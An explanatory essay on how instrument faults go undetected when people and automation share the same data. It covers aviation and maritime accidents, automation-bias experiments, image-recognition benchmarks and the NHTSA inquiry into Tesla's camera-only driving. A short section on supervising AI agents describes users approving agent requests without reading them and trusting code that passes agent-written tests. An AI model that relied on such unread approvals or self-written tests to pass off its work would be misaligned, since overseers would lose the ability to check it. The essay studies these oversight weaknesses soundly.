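A crew can also focus too much on a fault. On 1 January 2007, an Adam Air Boeing 737 was cruising over Indonesia when its inertial navigation units disagreed. Indonesian investigators found that both pilots worked on this problem for at least the last 13 minutes of the flight. To solve it, they switched one unit to another mode, which disconnected the autopilot. The aircraft rolled slowly to the right, and a warning sounded when the bank passed 35 degrees. The pilots did not level the wings in time. The aircraft dived and broke up, killing all 102 people on board. The navigation fault posed little immediate danger, and one pilot could have kept flying while the other looked for the cause.

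The crew of West Air Sweden 294 had hardly any time to diagnose their faulty display. On 8 January 2016, the cargo jet was cruising in darkness at 33,000 feet on its way from Oslo to Tromsø when the captain's attitude display falsely showed the nose rising steeply. The captain pushed the nose down. The aircraft hit the ground 80 seconds after it began to lose height, and both pilots died.

The first officer's display and the standby display were correct. The captain's display had briefly shown a message that the two main displays disagreed, then hid it because the display removed secondary information at extreme angles to reduce clutter. The rising speed and falling altitude also contradicted a steep climb, but the captain had only seconds to notice this while the instrument that pilots look at most showed an emergency.

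### The valve indicator at Three Mile Island

At Three Mile Island, the operators had hours instead of seconds to respond. The lamp that misled them showed only whether the relief valve's electromagnet had power, so it would go dark when the power was cut even if the valve had stuck open. The operators had some reason to suspect a stuck valve because, according to Surfing Complexity, the plant had installed the lamp after the same valve stuck open during start-up tests.

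A temperature sensor in the pipe beyond the valve offered an independent check, because escaping steam and hot water would heat the pipe. Its reading was higher than normal during the accident, but the indicator was behind a seven-foot-high control panel. The plant had not trained the operators to use it, and it was not among the instruments intended for use after an accident.

### Startle and surprise

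Loud alarms can interfere with the thinking needed to diagnose a fault. Researchers distinguish startle, a fast bodily and emotional reaction to something sudden or threatening, from surprise, which follows an event that does not fit a person's expectations. A silent instrument fault can surprise a pilot without startling them.

In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) tested 26 professional pilots in a moving simulator of a small twin-propeller aircraft. Each pilot flew eight scenarios alone, including a false stall alarm after a bird strike on the angle-of-attack sensor and a main display that went black. During each event the pilots also heard a series of numbers and had to click a button once for odd numbers and twice for even ones. A slower click indicated that the pilot had less attention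 to spare. Afterwards they rated their startle and surprise on scales from 1 to 5.

Each extra point of startle slowed the clicks by 49 milliseconds on average, after allowing for differences between pilots and scenarios. That amounts to only about 0.2 seconds between the lowest and highest startle ratings, which matters little for one click but could add up over a diagnosis with many steps. Surprise had no significant effect of its own.

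Although the aircraft flew normally, the false stall alarm kept sounding and disrupted the number task about as much as faults that required the pilot to fight the controls. The black display surprised the pilots, but its effect soon passed. They had an outside view and a backup display, and they could see at once which instrument had failed. The pilots knew they were in no real danger, so these results may understate the effect of startle in flight. The results also provide little evidence about how surprise affects diagnosis, because the number task did not require the pilots to explain the fault.

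### What training and procedures change

The clearest success is a routine check during take-off, in which the pilots compare their speed displays as the aircraft accelerates through 80 knots. The Boeing engineers credited this check for crews' good responses to wrong speed readings during take-off. It happens at a fixed moment, so it does not depend on anyone becoming suspicious, and the crew can still stop on the runway.

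Later in the flight, pilots can follow a procedure that doesn't require them to know which instrument is wrong. They set a pitch and engine power that produce a predictable speed for the aircraft's weight and configuration. For example, the usual first step for an A320 climbing below 10,000 feet with the flaps retracted is to set 10 degrees nose-up and climb power. The crew can then look up more exact values and work out which display is wrong. The crew of Air France 447 did not use this procedure when ice blocked their speed probes in 2009. The procedure relies on a correct attitude display, so it would not have helped the captain of West Air Sweden 294 unless he had switched to another one.

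Practising a procedure does not guarantee that a pilot will use it when a fault comes without warning. Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues (2023), in *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle*, describe an experiment by Kinney and O'Hare in which 45.5% of 22 pilots crashed or tried to land on water after an unexpected engine failure. None crashed when they expected the failure. In an experiment by Landman and colleagues, only 75% of 20 airline pilots followed the standard recovery from an unexpected stall. Neither experiment involved a wrong instrument, but both suggest that pilots who know which emergency is coming will look better prepared than they are. Diarra and colleagues therefore recommend training with varied and unexpected scenarios.

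The evidence on whether experience helps is mixed. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, older pilots and those with more flight hours lost less speed on the number task. In Beringer and Harris's first study, pilots who had recently experienced an autopilot failure tended to disconnect faster. But pilots with more recent instruction responded more slowly to the roll sensor fault, because more of them overpowered the autopilot first. Some organisations preferred their pilots to work with a mildly faulty autopilot, and a pilot who watches a fault for longer can describe it better to the mechanic. More training can therefore make pilots slower if it teaches them to investigate before they disconnect.

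Crews also need a quick way to tell each other that something is wrong. After the crash of West Air Sweden 294, Swedish investigators recommended that all of commercial aviation adopt standard first calls for unexpected situations. Such a call could prompt both pilots to compare their displays before either makes a large correction.

Beringer and Harris recommended that pilots regularly practice handling autopilot failures and that autopilots detect their own faults, disconnect and alert the pilot. The real autopilot on which they based their simulator was already designed to disconnect when the trim motor ran away, but they left this feature out to test the worst case. In that test, 13 of 24 pilots failed to recover.

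## When people and automation depend on each other's checks

When an autopilot disconnects because of a fault, safety depends on the pilot taking over correctly. While the autopilot stays on, the pilot usually trusts it to handle problems or sound an alarm. A person and a machine often use the same data, and people tend to check less when they think a machine is already checking, so the two may not be independent checks.

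### The chance that both miss a fault

The chance that a person and a machine both miss a fault is

P(both miss) = P(machine misses) × P(person misses, given that the machine missed)

If the machine misses 10% of faults and the person misses 10% of those, 1% of all faults go undetected. That rises to 6% if the person misses 60% of the faults the machine missed.

The person's overall success rate can hide this difference. Suppose the machine reports 90 out of 100 faults, and the person confirms all 90 and finds 4 of the other 10. The person has recognised 94% of the faults, but missed 60% of those that needed a second check because the machine had not reported them.

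The formula leaves out faults that the machine detects but the person handles badly. If the machine detects 90% of faults and hands control to the person each time, and the person fails to recover in 5% of those cases, the pair fails on another 4.5% of all faults. Designers therefore face two risks when a sensor becomes doubtful. The system can carry on without a clear warning, as on the cruise ship Royal Majesty in 1995, or hand over to someone who is not ready, as on Air France 447 in 2009.

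### Air France 447 after the autopilot disconnected

On 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 carrying 228 people from Rio de Janeiro to Paris was flying at night through cloud and light turbulence at 35,000 feet. The captain had gone to rest. The less experienced of the two copilots was flying and the other was monitoring. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) reconstructs the flight from recorders that searchers raised from the sea floor two years later.

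Ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, which measure the pressure of the oncoming air. The speed on the left display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The autopilot and then the autothrust disconnected, and the flight computers switched to a control mode without automatic stall protection.

| Time after disconnection | Event |
|---|---|
| 0–2 seconds | The aircraft rolls 8.4 degrees to the right. The flying copilot takes control and soon pulls the nose up. |
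| 5 seconds | The stall warning sounds briefly. |
| 11 seconds | The monitoring copilot says "we've lost the speeds". |
| 31 seconds | The left display shows a correct speed again, 223 knots. |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts again and sounds for 54 seconds. The flying copilot selects full thrust and keeps the nose up. |
| About 1 minute | All three speed displays agree again, at 185 knots. The climb peaks soon afterwards at about 38,000 feet. |
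| About 1 minute 40 seconds | The captain has just returned. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea, killing everyone on board. |

The ice corrupted the speed readings for only about a minute. By the time the displays matched again, the aircraft had lost much of its real speed in the climb. An aircraft at Mach 0.8 loses about 17% of its speed when it climbs 3,000 feet with only enough thrust to balance the drag. The engines were producing less thrust than that when the autopilot disconnected, because the crew had just chosen a slightly lower speed.

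In the first few seconds, the pilots only needed to correct the roll, because in this control mode the computers still held the aircraft close to level flight unless someone moved the stick forward or back. The flying copilot made large stick movements in both pitch and roll, and within ten seconds the nose was 11 degrees above the horizon, compared with about 2.5 in the cruise. BEA attributes the size of this first reaction to surprise and a lack of practice in flying by hand at high altitude. It could not establish why he kept pulling back on the stick.

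The monitoring copilot noticed the climb and told the flying copilot several times to descend. The nose came down to about 6 degrees, but the aircraft was still climbing. The monitoring copilot then resumed looking for the fault. He switched the right-hand display to another source of air data just as the original source was about to recover, so the flying copilot saw a false speed for longer.

### What the displays and warnings did

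The computers had detected the fault correctly. A check designed to recognise several blocked probes at once had triggered the change of control mode, but no message gave the crew that diagnosis. The message screen listed consequences, such as the loss of autothrust, in quick succession. It also gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have led the crew to think that flying too fast was the main danger.

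The flight director, two bars on the main display that show a pilot how to steer, made things worse. Unlike the autopilot, it came back by itself when the speed data became usable. Four seconds before the long stall warning, it reappeared with a target climb of 1,400 feet a minute. BEA considers it likely that the copilot who was flying tried to follow the bars, which would have made a stall warning seem wrong.

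The cockpit was also noisy, with an altitude alert sounding for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning. Nobody mentioned the stall warning when it came. The copilot at the controls may have mistaken the shaking of the stalling wing for a sign of excessive speed, since he later reduced thrust to idle and tried to extend the speed brakes.

Later the warning misled the crew even more directly. Deep in the stall, some measured speeds fell below 60 knots, so the system treated the angle of attack as invalid and silenced the warning. When the copilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning returned. At least twice he responded by raising the nose, which stopped it. A pilot guided by the warning alone would have learned to raise the nose, when recovery required lowering it.

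When the captain returned to the cockpit, the aircraft was falling with its nose up and an alarm kept starting and stopping. He had not seen the climb, and the copilots could not explain what had happened. By then the angle of attack was about 40 degrees, and BEA doubted that even a crew that understood the situation could have recovered.

The causes BEA lists include the false speeds, the copilot's control movements and the crew's failure to use the procedure for unreliable airspeed or recognise the stall. BEA also explains why other crews might do the same. Both copilots had practised the procedure in a simulator within the previous six months, but the scenario produced none of the messages they saw over the Atlantic. They had practised stalls at about 10,000 feet, where the margin before a stall is much larger than at cruising altitude, and they knew a warning was coming.

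### The conviction of Airbus and Air France

On 21 May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum. AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) reports that the court held them "solely and entirely responsible". A lower court had acquitted them in 2023 because it found mistakes but no proof that these had caused the crash. The presiding appeal judge, Sylvie Madec, said the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes in which the pilots acted.

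The prosecution had also reversed its position after asking the court to drop the charges in 2023. It later appealed, and on 26 November 2025 it requested convictions, according to Bir (2026), in *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 plane crash*. It argued that Airbus had underestimated the failures of the pitot probes and told crews too little about the risk, and that Air France had not trained or informed its pilots well enough about iced probes (Zougmore, 2026, *Crash du Rio-Paris*). An earlier AP investigation found that Airbus had known of problems with this type of probe since at least 2002, according to AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026). Both companies said they would appeal.

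The court and BEA agree that the industry had prepared the pilots badly for the situation they were reacting to. The word "solely" is harder to reconcile with BEA's findings, which include the pilots' own control movements. Crews in the earlier cases that BEA studied also failed to use the procedure but did not stray far from their flight paths, so missing training cannot explain the whole accident. BEA also had a different task from the court, because it investigates to improve safety and does not assign legal liability.

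### The Royal Majesty's 34 hours of dead reckoning

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with about 1,500 people on board. Within roughly an hour, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose, but the crew received almost no sign that anything had changed. The receiver gave a short audible alarm and switched to dead reckoning, which calculates a position from the last known one and the ship's heading and speed through the water. This method does not correct for wind or current pushing the ship sideways.

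The receiver kept displaying a latitude and longitude, with small letters marking the change of method. It also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's software did not use that label and kept steering by the calculated positions. The officers did not notice the change for about 34 hours. On the night of 10 June, the ship ran aground on a shoal east of Nantucket, about 17 nautical miles from its intended route. Nobody was hurt.

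A drift of 17 miles in 34 hours is half a mile an hour, too slow to notice between hourly positions. The autopilot could compare the GPS position with its own dead reckoning and raise an alarm if they differed. But with the antenna disconnected, the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, with the same heading and speed, so the two positions agreed. The officers plotted their hourly positions on the chart from the same GPS receiver.

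The bridge also had a working Loran-C receiver, which finds a position from radio stations on land and did not depend on the GPS antenna. The two receivers' positions would have diverged by half a mile an hour, or about five miles after ten hours. The officers treated Loran as a backup in case the GPS failed. They did not think the GPS had failed, so they did not compare the positions.

Even checks against buoys outside the ship did not reveal the GPS error in time. The chief officer saw a radar echo roughly where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lane. It was a different buoy, but it seemed to confirm the GPS position. The next officer on watch did not see the following buoy but told the captain he had.

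The first alarm from the Royal Majesty's receiver lasted only about a second. After that, the crew were likely to miss the fault because nearly all their routine checks used the receiver's position. The officers needed an alarm that lasted until somebody acknowledged it. The Air France 447 crew knew at once that something was wrong, so even a short alarm could have helped them if it had named the fault.

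### Experiments on automation bias

People can also rely too much on a machine when correct instruments are right in front of them. Researchers on automation bias distinguish omission errors, in which someone misses a problem because an automatic aid did not report it, from commission errors, in which someone follows a wrong instruction from the aid despite other evidence. Skitka measured both in *Automation*, a report on experiments for NASA.

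In the first experiment, 80 students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button when they passed certain points on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in a red zone. About half had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told them that the gauges and map were always right and that the aid was sometimes wrong. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

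Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%. Students without it missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. The aid missed 6% of all events, so about 2.4% of all events went unnoticed by both the aid and the student. If students with the aid had stayed as watchful as those without it, that share would have been about 0.18%, less than a tenth as large.

Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. The aid would be worth using if all events mattered equally, but not if the six it missed were the dangerous ones. The scores are not fully comparable, because any response to those six events counted as noticing them, even a wrong one. Skitka's discussion gives the aided students' accuracy on those six events as 65%, but an average of 2.44 misses out of six works out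 at 59%.

Commission errors were more common. Students followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions, although the gauge or map that contradicted each one was on the same screen. Only one student made no such error. Yet the students underestimated how reliable the aid was, judging that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds, which suggests that their sense of responsibility mattered as well as how reliable they thought the aid was.

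A second experiment compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs to test whether a colleague helps. On average, participants missed 1.85 of six unannounced events, and the pairs did no better than the individuals. If two people watch independently and each misses 31% of these events, only about 10% of the events should be missed by both.

The second person in each pair also had to solve multiplication problems, which stood in for a copilot's other duties, so the experiment does not show how well a colleague with no other task would do. A parallel NASA study also found automation bias in two-person crews of pilots, but it did not compare them with pilots working alone.

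Skitka also found that telling participants they must verify the aid's instructions had no significant effect, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each one. Compared with the usual training, explaining the two kinds of error and how to avoid them cut commission errors by about a third, from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but participants still followed a wrong instruction 43% of the time. The explanation did not reduce omission errors. A warning about bias can lead people to double-check an instruction on the screen, but they have no instruction to check when the aid fails to report a fault.

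The participants were students who had practised for a few minutes, and the aid was wrong far more often than a certified autopilot is, so these percentages should not be applied to airline crews. In a 2010 review of the wider literature, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. They explained it largely through attention. People with several tasks shift their attention away from the one a machine seems to be handling, which is often sensible until the machine fails.

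### Overseeing AI agents

Software agents based on language models bring the same problem into office work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who supervise such agents gradually lose the skills and attention they need to do it. An agent can take many steps quickly and repeatedly ask for permission to continue, so users begin to approve requests without reading them closely. The paper builds on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get at handling its failures.

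In one of the paper's examples, experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. If the agent also wrote the tests, a single misunderstanding could affect both the code and the tests, much as both sides of the comparison on the Royal Majesty used the same position.

Mitchell and colleagues add that a careless approval can have a lasting effect if developers use it as feedback to train the next model. Their position paper gives reasons to expect more joint misses, but it includes no experiment to measure them.

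### Ways to reduce the dependence

The most direct remedy is to give the person data that the machine does not use. The Loran receiver provided such data, but it only works as a check if someone compares it with the GPS. A computer can compare them continuously and leave the person to investigate any disagreement. For the A330, BEA suggested that information about the angle of attack and the aircraft's energy might have helped the pilots make sense of the stall warning. It also recommended adding a visual signal to the audible warning, and questioned whether the flight director should return without the crew doing anything.

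A display can also show where a value came from and how old it is. "Calculated position, last satellite fix 20 hours ago" would have been much harder to overlook than two small letters. On Air France 447, a message that the computers had rejected the speed data would have pointed the crew to the right procedure. Such a label must not depend on the faulty data, or it may disappear when the crew needs it, as the stall warning did.

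A gradual handover could give people time to understand a fault before they have to act. An autopilot could hold the last safe pitch and engine power for a while and display why it is about to disconnect. This would have prevented the A330's sudden climb, but the autopilot could not have held those settings for long, because the thrust had frozen slightly below what level flight required. In that control mode, the aircraft could eventually have stalled without anyone touching the stick. The autopilot would also need a correct attitude reading, as does the pilots' procedure of setting a known pitch and power.

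People also need to do the task themselves occasionally. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating supervisors and preserving their practical skills, but report no measured effect. In a 1996 experiment, Parasuraman and two colleagues found that volunteers who took back a monitoring task for ten minutes midway through a session detected more of the automation's later failures. BEA's findings suggest that pilots' practice should include flying by hand at high altitude.

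## Image-recognition systems and human eyes on degraded pictures

Researchers can compare people and programs directly on degraded photographs by showing both the same damaged file and counting the correct answers. Pilots and flight computers seldom receive a fault in the same form, because the pilot sees a display and the computer receives a stream of numbers. In 2018, people did far better than programs on such photograph tests. By 2025, the best programs matched people on some severe distortions and outperformed them on others.

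### How a network turns pixels into a label

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel, usually in red, green and blue. A neural network for image recognition passes these numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Units in the early layers typically respond to small patterns such as edges. Later layers combine those responses into textures, parts and whole objects, and the last layer gives each possible label a score. During training, an algorithm uses a large set of labelled pictures to adjust the weights in this arithmetic until the correct label usually scores highest.

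Noise and blur change the values in an image-recognition network from the first layer onwards. Suppose a unit subtracts each pixel's brightness from that of its right-hand neighbour and detects an edge if the difference is above 30. At a sharp border where the brightness jumps from 50 to 200, the difference is 150. If blur spreads the jump over ten equal steps, each difference is only 15, and the unit misses the edge. Noise creates false edges. On a plain grey wall, random noise with a standard deviation of 20 produces differences with a standard deviation of about 28, so the unit falsely detects an edge at about 14% of positions. The later layers then receive a pattern of edges unlike any in training, which makes the picture an out-of-distribution input. From that pattern, they may compute the features of a different object.

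The network usually converts its scores into confidences with the softmax formula:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the score of label i, and the sum runs over all labels. If a clear photograph of a cat scores 9 for "cat", 5 for "dog" and 2 for "bird", the confidence in "cat" is 98%. Suppose heavy noise then lowers the scores to −3 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and −6 for "bird". The top label is now "dog", again with 98% confidence, although every score has dropped. Softmax uses only the gaps between scores, and the confidences always add up to 100%, so weak evidence for every label doesn't by itself lower the highest confidence.

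Confidence can even rise as a picture gets stranger. If a corruption doubles the strength of the features that the last layer adds up, it roughly doubles the top label's lead in score. With a single rival label, raising the lead from 2 to 4 raises confidence from 88% to 98%. Training does little to prevent this, because it adjusts the weights only for the pictures in the training set, and ordinary training sets contain no pictures labelled "impossible to tell". The system can therefore give a plausible but wrong label with high confidence and no sign of a fault.

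### From Geirhos and colleagues to LAION-C

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos and colleagues (2018) found that people were much better than networks at recognising images with noise and distortions absent from the networks' training data. ImageNet-C, a standard test introduced in 2019, adds noise, blur and similar corruptions to photographs from the ImageNet dataset. Networks trained only on clean photographs performed poorly on it.

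Later networks did much better, but it was hard to say why. Developers had begun to train them on huge collections of pictures from the web, many of them blurred, noisy or heavily compressed. A high score on ImageNet-C could therefore mean that a network can handle kinds of degradation it wasn't trained on, or just that its training data included many similarly degraded pictures.

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these explanations with *LAION-C*, a test named after LAION, one of the large web collections. It uses six distortions so artificial that they should be rare even on the web. The researchers compared the test's pictures with LAION's using a standard measure of how much two sets of pictures differ in a network's internal features. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

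The test sorts pictures into 16 classes, such as boat, chair and snake, so random guessing is right about 6% of the time. Each distortion comes at five intensities, from one that barely affects recognition to one that makes it nearly impossible. The researchers ran 58 vision models on more than 130,000 distorted pictures, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a smaller selection. They also tested 19 students in a dark laboratory. Each student saw a picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons, with bonus payments for good scores. The students completed 11,400 trials in all.

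| Distortion | What it does to the picture | Best model against best person | One large model, before and after training on the distortions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces small tiles with other pictures of similar colour | About level | 45.2% → 80.6% |
| Glitched | Shifts segments and colours and adds horizontal lines | About level | 69.8% → 96.8% |
| Vertical lines | Rebuilds the picture from bent vertical strokes | About level, with people ahead at the strongest setting | 51.2% → 93.6% |
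| Stickers | Pastes patches of other images on top | Model far ahead | 24.6% → 67.4% |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with squares, circles and stars | Model far ahead | 64.4% → 89.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid | Model far ahead | 88.2% → 97.8% |

The last column shows that the distorted pictures still held enough information to identify most of the objects, and how much familiarity with them helps. The same model scored 99.8% on undistorted pictures, so its low first scores came from the distortions, not from trouble with the 16 classes.

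The best models did much better than people even on two distortions that were meant to test strengths of human vision. People mentally complete partly hidden objects from infancy, which should have helped with the geometric shapes, and their eyes adapt to local changes in light, which should have helped with the checkerboard.

These results compare the best model with the best person, so they are better evidence of what a machine can do than of how a typical one performs. Most of the models still scored lower than people on the mosaic and glitched pictures. Scores also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points among nine models trained on the same web collection, compared with about 10 on other common tests.

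The 2.5-second limit may have lowered people's scores, since someone examining a doubtful photograph at work can look for longer or zoom in. But chance may have raised the best individual scores. The 11,400 trials average 380 for each combination of distortion and intensity, or 20 per person if everyone saw every combination equally often. With 20 trials, a person whose true accuracy is 50% will often score 60%, and the best of 19 such people will usually score higher still. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the machines' large leads.

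Li and colleagues suspect that the models also use the background. For example, water around a half-hidden object suggests a boat. Using the background is legitimate in a test like this one, but it would mislead a model shown a boat on a lawn.

### Whether machines make the same mistakes as people

Two observers with the same accuracy can fail on the same pictures or on different ones. Error consistency measures this as

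κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two observers agree on a picture if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pictures. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. Both are then wrong on 10% of pictures, compared with 4% if their errors were independent.

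Li and colleagues found values from 0 to 0.4 between people and models, about the same range as for older networks. The models had become more accurate but no more like people. This difference makes a program more useful as a second check, but it also means the program will sometimes fail on pictures that a person finds easy, so its failures are harder to foresee.

Different distortions are hard to compare because nobody knows how much blur is equivalent to a given amount of noise. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an existing set of human and model answers and ranked the distortions by how far they lowered human accuracy. The 65 distorted conditions and the clean pictures fell into four groups. In the hardest group, people did no better than chance and no longer tended to get the same pictures wrong. Researchers learn little about people or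 models by comparing them on such pictures.

In the two middle groups, models that combine vision with language had the most consistently human-like errors. No model matched people as closely as people matched each other. A second measure is how often two observers chose the same wrong label for pictures they both got wrong. On mildly difficult pictures, several models came close to the human level on this measure. These models confused objects much as people do, but not on the same pictures. Only four people judged each condition, so the human benchmark is uncertain.

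### Recognising that a picture is distorted

A program can identify a cat in a heavily blurred picture without detecting the blur. In sensor terms, this is fault tolerance without fault detection. That is enough while the answer is right, but a system that should slow down, request a better picture or warn somebody must also detect the blur.

*DistortBench* (Goyal, Eppa and Bannihatti Kumar, 2026) tested how well 18 vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and answer in text, can identify the type and strength of a distortion. Applying 27 distortions at five strengths to 100 photographs gave 13,500 pictures. For each picture, a model had to choose the correct type and strength from four options, such as moderate Gaussian blur or very strong JPEG compression. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

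The best model, Qwen3.5 27B, scored 61.9%. Three people with imaging experience averaged 60.2% on a sample of 256 pictures, and their majority vote scored 65.7%. Goyal and colleagues call the gap between the vote and the best model indicative rather than conclusive because the human sample was small. The 95% confidence interval for the vote is 59.4% to 71.5%, which includes the model's score.

The vote's score also benefited from leaving out the 23 of 256 pictures on which all three people disagreed. The vote was right on about 153 of the remaining 233. Counting the 23 as failures would lower its score to about 60%, slightly below the model's. A cautious reading is that the best model and an experienced person are about equally good at this task, and that most models are worse.

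People and models found different distortions hard. People correctly identified 83.3% of the pictures with artefacts from noise removal, while the models averaged 26.2%, barely better than guessing. However, the human figure rests on about ten pictures, because 256 pictures were spread over 27 distortions. Both people and models were better at naming the type of distortion than at judging its strength, which the models more often underestimated than overestimated. GPT-5.4, the only proprietary model in the test, scored 38.4% on the mildest distortions and 72.9% on the strongest. In four of five pairs of model versions, the one that reasoned step by step did worse than the one that answered directly.

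The question told every participant that something was wrong with the picture, and none of the four options was "no distortion". The test therefore measures how well participants identify a distortion they already know is there. It cannot show how often a model would mention a fault in a picture unprompted, or report a fault in an undistorted one.

### Vision-language models and their stated confidence

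How bad a picture looks to a person poorly predicts how much it will reduce a model's accuracy. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open models on 133 kinds and strengths of corruption. On a test of general visual questions, a strong change in brightness lowered the accuracy of nine of the models by an average of 1.6 percentage points, while a mild "glass blur", which displaces pixels slightly as frosted glass does, lowered it by 8.1. Flipping a picture upside down did more damage than 39 of the 42 corruptions at their strongest setting. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from geometric distortion and from enlarging the picture, a routine step in many image-processing programs.

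Most mild corruptions did almost no harm. A few kinds caused most of the failures, so an average over all corruptions would hide those failures, and a person skimming the incoming pictures for bad ones might well miss the most harmful ones.

Saxena and colleagues also tested models without the pictures. One model, Qwen3-VL-8B, answered 90.2% of the questions correctly with clean pictures and about 42% with none, because the wording of a question and its options often reveals the answer. A sensible answer is therefore weak evidence that a model could see what it was asked about.

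A model could make up for such errors by reporting less confidence when a picture is poor. Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Know What You do not Know*, asked GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus to rate their confidence in each answer, then added noise, blur or compression in five steps. On easy questions, accuracy fell slightly while confidence stayed fairly stable, and all three models were overconfident throughout. In one example, GPT-4 Vision correctly identified a tag on a sheep's ear with 95% confidence. With a little noise added, it found nothing unusual about the sheep, again with 95% confidence.

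The researchers measured the gap between confidence and accuracy by grouping answers with similar confidence and averaging the gaps across groups, giving larger groups more weight. If a model gives 90% confidence on 20 answers and gets 12 right, that group's gap is 30 points. The average gap grew steadily with every kind of corruption on the hard questions, but on the easy ones it grew clearly only with noise, and mainly for Claude and Gemini.

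The models sometimes declined to answer when a picture was badly damaged, which is the right response. GPT-4 Vision refused most often on blurred pictures and also had the smallest gap there, but refusals did not explain its advantage on the other kinds of damage. The experiment used only 36 easy and 29 hard questions, and the models date from 2023 and 2024. Newer models may judge uncertainty better, so the results are more a warning about the method than a measurement of current products. A model computes its stated confidence from the same damaged picture as its answer.

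### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software fails to recognise poor visibility and therefore fails to warn the driver. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises, and it relies on cameras alone. Tesla began to drop radar from its cars in mid-2021, and it introduced a "degradation detection system" that is supposed to detect when the camera images aren't clear enough.

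NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024, after four crashes, and upgraded it to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. The document that opened the analysis, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and lists nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. The agency planned to examine six more recent incidents that might be related.

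In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the system either did not recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras or did not alert the driver until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which the system again detected no problem or alerted the driver too late. The software had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Glare had thus affected both the driving and the system's ability to warn that its cameras were impaired, much as false speed readings silenced the stall warning on Air France 447. Radar would have given the car a second kind of measurement, unaffected by sunlight.

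Tesla began to develop an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened the previous November. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla said that a technique called "direct photon-counting" eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data prevented it from identifying all crashes uniformly, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting.

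In a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2 July 2026), NHTSA asked why the company had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. A driver who is looking at the road can easily miss a silent message. The letter also lists public statements for Tesla to confirm or correct, including a company post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Another request concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it relevant to what Tesla knew about the limits of cameras, but the title alone does not establish what Tesla's engineers concluded.

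Making the system quicker to react to poor visibility would risk more false braking. NHTSA separately investigated Teslas that slowed suddenly on clear roads. *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026) reports that complaints rose after the move to cameras alone, but also after a recall had drawn attention to the problem. Reported incidents fell from 45 in 2024 to 19 in 2025, and NHTSA closed the case in 2026. In its July letter, the agency asked whether changes that reduced false braking in poor visibility had also led the software to miss more real hazards.

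Tesla had until 12 August to answer. An engineering analysis is the last step before NHTSA either closes a case or pushes for a recall (Electrek, 2026). After a Tesla hit a police car in California on 13 October 2026, Digital Trends described the investigation as still under way. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was on during the crash.

### Why still pictures do not settle driving

LAION-C does not show that cameras now cope with bad visibility better than drivers do. A car receives many pictures a second, but low sun affects them all alike (a common-mode fault). If its errors were independent, a network that misses a vehicle in 20% of pictures would have about a one in 10 million chance of missing it in ten in a row. In low sun, that chance may stay close to 20%.

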